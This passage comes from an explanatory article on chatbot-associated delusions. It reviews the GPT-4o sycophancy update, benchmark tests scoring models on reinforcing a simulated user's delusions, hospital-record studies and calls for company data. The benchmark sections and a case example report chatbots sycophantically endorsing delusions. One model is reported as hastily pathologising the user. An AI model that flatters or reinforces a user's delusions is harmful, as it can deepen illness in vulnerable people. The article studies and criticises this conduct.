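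The episode supports Pollak's point about the companies' power, at least in showing that a company can change how a chatbot behaves for millions of people almost overnight. Whether the update made more people deluded is much less certain, because nobody has a reliable count of cases before, during and after it. Cases linked to GPT-4o also kept appearing long after the withdrawal. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, which Pollak co-wrote, call the timing "suggestive" but say the surge may partly reflect increased attention.

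Pollak generalises from this episode with the phrase "dials of belief". Morrin and colleagues, who include Pollak, treat a chatbot's replies as testimony, like the word of an acquaintance, and ask what makes a user give that testimony more weight. Their "dials" are the settings that might do so, including the features Pollak listed for The Observer, how the chatbot's voice sounds and how fast it answers. For example, a chatbot with a long memory can bring back a theme from last week, which makes a private theory feel more coherent than it is. The idea has some experimental support, since short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot have made people's political views more extreme and more certain. But Morrin and colleagues present most of the effects on belief as hypotheses and say nobody yet knows which settings matter most. That is more cautious than Pollak's comment to The Observer about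 "very profound effects".

### Tests on simulated and real conversations

Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, tested how differently chatbots respond to a user who is already deluded. In a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5, a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. Nicholls and colleagues then gave five models either none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by a new message from Lee. Lee wanted to stop his psychiatric medication in one message and to cut himself off from his family in another. Human raters who didn't know which model had written each reply scored it from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting or adding to the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

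| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o did much worse in the longer conversation, with its risk score rising from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all of it. GPT-5.2 and Claude became safer, apparently because the history made it more obvious that Lee was ill. This is good evidence that reinforcing a delusion is an avoidable fault. But it comes from one fictional user, and mostly from a single reply to each message. The test also used the original May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it can't show what the April 2025 update did.

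Nicholls's team accessed the models through the developer interface, where they can behave differently than in the ordinary chat window. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the two for GPT-4o and GPT-5. One reviewer wrote that GPT-5 calmed the user's more delusional impulses in the developer interface, while another saw it, in the chat window, redirect the user and reinforce the delusion in the same sentence.

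Companies have since replaced the models Nicholls tested, and newer results are better but uneven. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 went along with a simulated user's delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, against 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53–61% for three smaller models that anyone can download. For *DelusionEval* (2026), researchers took real chat logs from people who had become deluded and let newer models write the next reply. Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed a delusion in 12.3% of replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 32.1% and Grok 4.20 in 62.3%. According to Stanford University's summary, every model did better than the chatbots in the original logs, but all still endorsed some delusions. Longer histories generally made the replies worse, so the improvement Nicholls saw in his two safest models may not be typical.

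A chatbot can score low for agreeing with delusions and still be unhelpful. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 quickly treated ambiguous early experiences as symptoms and advised the user to disengage, with little chance to examine the beliefs first. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the problem only after a long exchange, when the ideas could already have become fixed.

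These tests did not measure whether anyone became ill, but they show that chatbots can behave in the ways the more worrying explanations require, and that some do so far more than others. Replacing a sycophantic model with a safer one should noticeably change the number of people who fall ill if chatbots trigger episodes, but should make little difference if they only reveal illnesses that were already developing. Nobody has yet been able to check this.

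### Is this just the newest technology in an old illness?

The psychologists Carlbring and Andersson (2025) argue in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that people with psychosis have always worked the media of their day, including books, films, radio and television, into their delusions. They see "AI psychosis" as a familiar illness in a new form. A much older example is Charles VI of France, who believed he was made of glass and had iron rods sewn into his clothes so that he wouldn't break. Over the next two centuries, as Venetian glassmakers perfected clear glass, a new and precious material, many other Europeans came to believe they were made of glass too.

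The usual reply is that chatbots, unlike glass and radio, respond to the user. Morrin told Scientific American that the mere idea of earlier technologies could inspire paranoia, whereas a chatbot converses with users and reinforces what they believe. Augustin and colleagues describe a man who suspected his mother of spying on him. When he switched off a printer they shared and she reacted angrily, the chatbot called her reaction "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset". A man with the same suspicion in 1960 might have found hidden messages on television, but the television couldn't have responded to his account of a family argument with a new reason to distrust his mother.

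Carlbring and Andersson largely accept this. They agree that interactivity increases the risk, because it makes it easier for a machine to reinforce a delusion, and they want companies to design against it. Augustin and colleagues propose only as a working hypothesis that delusions are shifting from being about technology to being built with it. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, and both could be right. A chatbot can make a delusion more elaborate and more dangerous, as it seems to have done for the man with the printer, without increasing the number of people who become deluded.

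## How common it is, and the research Pollak asks for

Pollak noted on The Thinking Mind Podcast that emergency departments aren't full of people with AI-associated delusions, despite all the coverage. The condition may be rare, but hospitals may also be treating people without connecting their illness to a chatbot, and some of those affected may never go to hospital.

Hospitals can miss cases, as happened with Jim, the sign-maker in the Observer investigation. According to the Pulitzer Center, his family took him to several emergency departments, which sent him home each time, and months passed before anyone linked his psychosis to Grok. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a chatbot had supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.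 Drugs had set off his mania, so a hospital counting diagnoses would probably list him as a drug case.

### Reports to a support group

The Human Line Project, the support group that gives Pollak's team access to cases, began in summer 2025, according to Futurism. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian in his twenties, founded it. By March 2026 the group had collected stories from 22 countries, according to a Guardian article quoted in Stephen (2026). The highest count so far is 414, compared with The Observer's 376. The website Audience Intelligence takes the higher figure from a BBC investigation.

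Pollak's group is studying self-reported cases, whose outcomes he described as "all pretty bad". The better outcomes included divorce or estrangement from family, and the worst were deaths, including murder.

Nobody can work out a rate from such reports. Dividing 414 by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users gives about one in two million, but that mainly reflects how few users have heard of the group. Case counts also can't show which products are riskier. Pollak said most of the harmful cases he had seen involved general-purpose chatbots, not companion apps such as Replika. But far more people use ChatGPT than Replika, so ChatGPT could produce more cases even if it were safer.

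### OpenAI's weekly estimate

The largest number in the coverage comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that around 0.07% of users active in a given week showed "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people, the figure The Observer printed.

Psychosis is not especially rare. The World Health Organization has estimated that schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 300. If ChatGPT's 800 million users were typical of the world's population, about 2.7 million of them would have schizophrenia, nearly five times OpenAI's figure. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since most people with schizophrenia aren't in crisis in any given week and many wouldn't reveal it to a chatbot. Still, ChatGPT would have many psychotic users even if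 it had no effect on anyone's mental health. OpenAI has an obvious interest in making a similar point, but it is right that mental health symptoms exist in all human societies.

To learn anything about cause, researchers would have to know who was ill before they started using ChatGPT, and compare heavy users with similar people who use it little or not at all. The estimate includes none of this information. It is also a weekly figure, and the same person could appear many times, so it doesn't show how many people became ill in a year.

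The estimate may also be far from the true number. OpenAI warns that a system for detecting something so rare has to tolerate false alarms. Wrongly flagging 0.05% of healthy users would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000. The system could also miss people whose messages look ordinary. A member of OpenAI's wellbeing council told The Observer that the council didn't know how the company had arrived at the figure.

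OpenAI classifies "isolated delusions" as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania, and it doesn't say whether its 0.07% estimate includes them. The estimate may therefore leave out many of the people Pollak has in mind.

### Hospital records

Two research teams, one in Denmark and one in the United States, have searched psychiatric records for mentions of chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University who warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions, led the Danish search, which Petrova (2026) describes in detail in *AI and mental health*. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) covers the American search, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

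| | Central Denmark Region | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients in psychiatric care | Nearly 54,000 | 215,712 |
| Search | "Chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings | AI-related keywords, keeping only patients with a psychotic-disorder diagnosis |
| Patients found | 126 | 73, after removing incidental mentions |
| Possible harm | 38, including 11 with delusions | 28 whose chatbot use seemed to worsen psychosis |

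In Denmark, two researchers read the notes independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. Apart from the 11 patients with delusions, they found six whose chatbot use may have contributed to suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five whose use had worsened an eating disorder. Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

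The most revealing Danish figure may be that only 126 patients, about one in 430, had a note that mentioned a chatbot. The real share who used one was almost certainly far higher, since doctors in the region don't routinely ask about chatbot use. The only product the search named was ChatGPT, and the search stopped in June 2025, only a few months after the first wave of press reports.

Østergaard said in Aarhus University's *New research* that his team was "only seeing the tip of the iceberg", and lawyers and other researchers used the same image when speaking to The Observer. The records very likely miss cases, but nobody knows how many. Even a large undercount would be compatible with what Pollak sees in emergency departments. If ten times as many patients had delusions linked to chatbots as the records show, there would be about 110 in nearly three years in a region of 1.4 million people,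 or less than one a week across all its psychiatric services.

Clinicians at Vanderbilt began a study after noticing a rise in patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). They found 28 cases in more than three years, or fewer than one a month, so doctors can notice a real increase even while cases are rare.

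Bergson and colleagues sorted these cases using Torous and his colleagues' scheme. They judged the chatbot to be an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, the object of a delusion in six, and a catalyst in someone previously healthy in only three. This broadly supports Pollak's view that most patients were already vulnerable, though the researchers worked from doctors' notes and didn't have the patients' conversations with the chatbots.

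Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of the 17 patients whose chatbot use was harmless. But most of the 28 already had a psychiatric history. Twenty-five had taken psychiatric medication, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. The headline in Psychiatric News slightly overstates the finding, because Bergson and colleagues counted how many of their cases were first episodes, not how many first-episode patients had trouble with chatbots. Doctors may also ask more questions when someone becomes psychotic for the first time, which would make them more likely to hear about a chatbot.

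The median age of the 28 Vanderbilt patients was 27.5, which counts against Pollak's suggestion that the people affected tend to be older than most people with a first episode of schizophrenia. However, such a small sample from one hospital is hardly conclusive.

Bergson and colleagues put the prevalence at 0.013%, the share of psychiatric patients at a single centre who had a psychosis diagnosis and a relevant note at some point in three years. They say this "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, the share of all ChatGPT users whom a computer flagged in one week. The comparison means little because the figures cover different populations and periods and were measured differently. OpenAI's figure is also about five times as high.

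### What Pollak wants to measure

Pollak's group hopes to run a surveillance study with the Royal College of Psychiatrists. In such a study, psychiatrists across a country report every patient who fits an agreed definition, which gives researchers a count from a known population. This would probably be the best available way to resolve his puzzle about emergency departments. Pollak was still saying "hopefully" when he described the study in mid-2026, and there appears to have been no public announcement since then that it has begun.

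The group also plans to search electronic health records, where it will have the same problem as the Danish team, that doctors can record only what they know. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, notes that some patients mention using a chatbot but not what they have told it. A psychiatrist might then record only "uses ChatGPT" for someone who has spent a month planning a secret mission with it. Bergson and colleagues recommend that clinicians routinely ask about AI use, and *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* (2026) offers a structure for asking why the patient uses AI, how attached they are to it and how it affects their daily life. If clinicians start asking routinely, recorded cases will rise even if the true number stays the same.

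Pollak would most like to link chat logs to what happened to the people who wrote them. Researchers could then see how many conversations that look delusional are followed by a hospital admission, and how many have no serious consequences. He called this very difficult, ethically and technically. The logs would contain some of the most private things people have ever written, and anyone linking them to medical records would have to identify the writers.

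He also complained that technology companies weren't giving his group access to their data. Only the companies know how many people use each model, for how long and with which settings. Without those figures, a hundred cases could mean a serious danger or a tiny one. With them, researchers could check whether more conversations turned delusional during the GPT-4o update of April 2025 than in the weeks before and after. Some outsiders have worked with company data. According to a Sky News item that Stephen quotes, Anthropic and the University of Toronto jointly analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found "rare but concerning" cases of what they called reality distortion. Pollak, however, wants researchers to be able to study the companies' products independently.

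Even with full access, it would be difficult to separate real delusional conversations from fake ones, which hundreds of researchers now hold with chatbots to test their safety. Pollak said it was hard to know whether an alarming log came from someone becoming ill or from "a researcher from King's or Oxford or Stanford". A few hundred testers would barely affect an estimate of 560,000 people, but they could have a much larger effect on a study of the most extreme conversations, because those are what they try to produce. Companies could remove many of the tests by excluding traffic from the developer interface, but this would not remove tests that researchers run in the ordinary chat window.

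Other researchers want similar studies. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard's programme begins with case reports from clinical practice and also includes interviews with patients and controlled experiments. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, included 119 papers, but only seven were about AI psychosis, and those were mostly theoretical.

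### Demands on companies and psychiatrists

Companies have partly met Pollak's 2025 request for psychiatrists on their safety teams. That October, an article in Psychiatric Times (2025) accused them of excluding mental health professionals from the training of chatbots. Within weeks, OpenAI announced that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had written ideal answers and rated its chatbots' replies. It also said it would test how future models handle psychosis, mania and emotional reliance, as it already did for suicide and self-harm. The clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable, so hiring more of them won't by itself settle how a chatbot should answer.

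OpenAI has also hired psychiatrists and set up its eight-member wellbeing council, but the council can only advise. The council opposed a planned "adult mode" for sexual conversations. OpenAI initially decided to go ahead, but later shelved the feature, saying it had higher priorities. Østergaard doesn't think companies should be left to judge the safety of their own products, and told Aarhus University that central regulation is needed.

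Pollak is just as critical of his own profession. He said psychiatrists respond to AI by talking about analysing large data sets, writing clinic letters faster or designing special therapy apps, while most people who want help from a chatbot use a general-purpose one. He thinks psychiatrists risk "consigning ourselves to irrelevance", and expected to get into trouble with colleagues for saying so.

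The research literature gives Pollak some support. Diel and colleagues found that earlier reviews had concentrated on chatbots as clinical tools, often used under professional supervision, although much of the reported harm involved people using ordinary chatbots alone. In the surveys they cite, 24% to 48.7% of users had turned to such systems for their mental health. The British medicines regulator and an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration have likewise focused on mental health applications, calling for them to be safe, but a general-purpose chatbot may not count as one.

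Professional bodies have started to pay attention to the wider problem. In 2025, the American Psychiatric Association's news service published Preda's special report on AI-induced psychosis, which discussed safeguards for developers and guidance for clinicians. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026) describes psychologists as pushing for protection for vulnerable users, though neither organisation can make a company share its data.

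Patients have gained less influence than clinicians. Pollak wants people with any mental illness, not only illness linked to AI, to be involved in design, because he fears that chatbots will otherwise exclude them or repeat existing biases. In its Lancet Psychiatry paper, the King's group also calls for safeguards that users and clinicians design together, as DIGIT reported. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement describes the clinicians' work at length and mentions "user research", but describes no role for people who have been psychotic.
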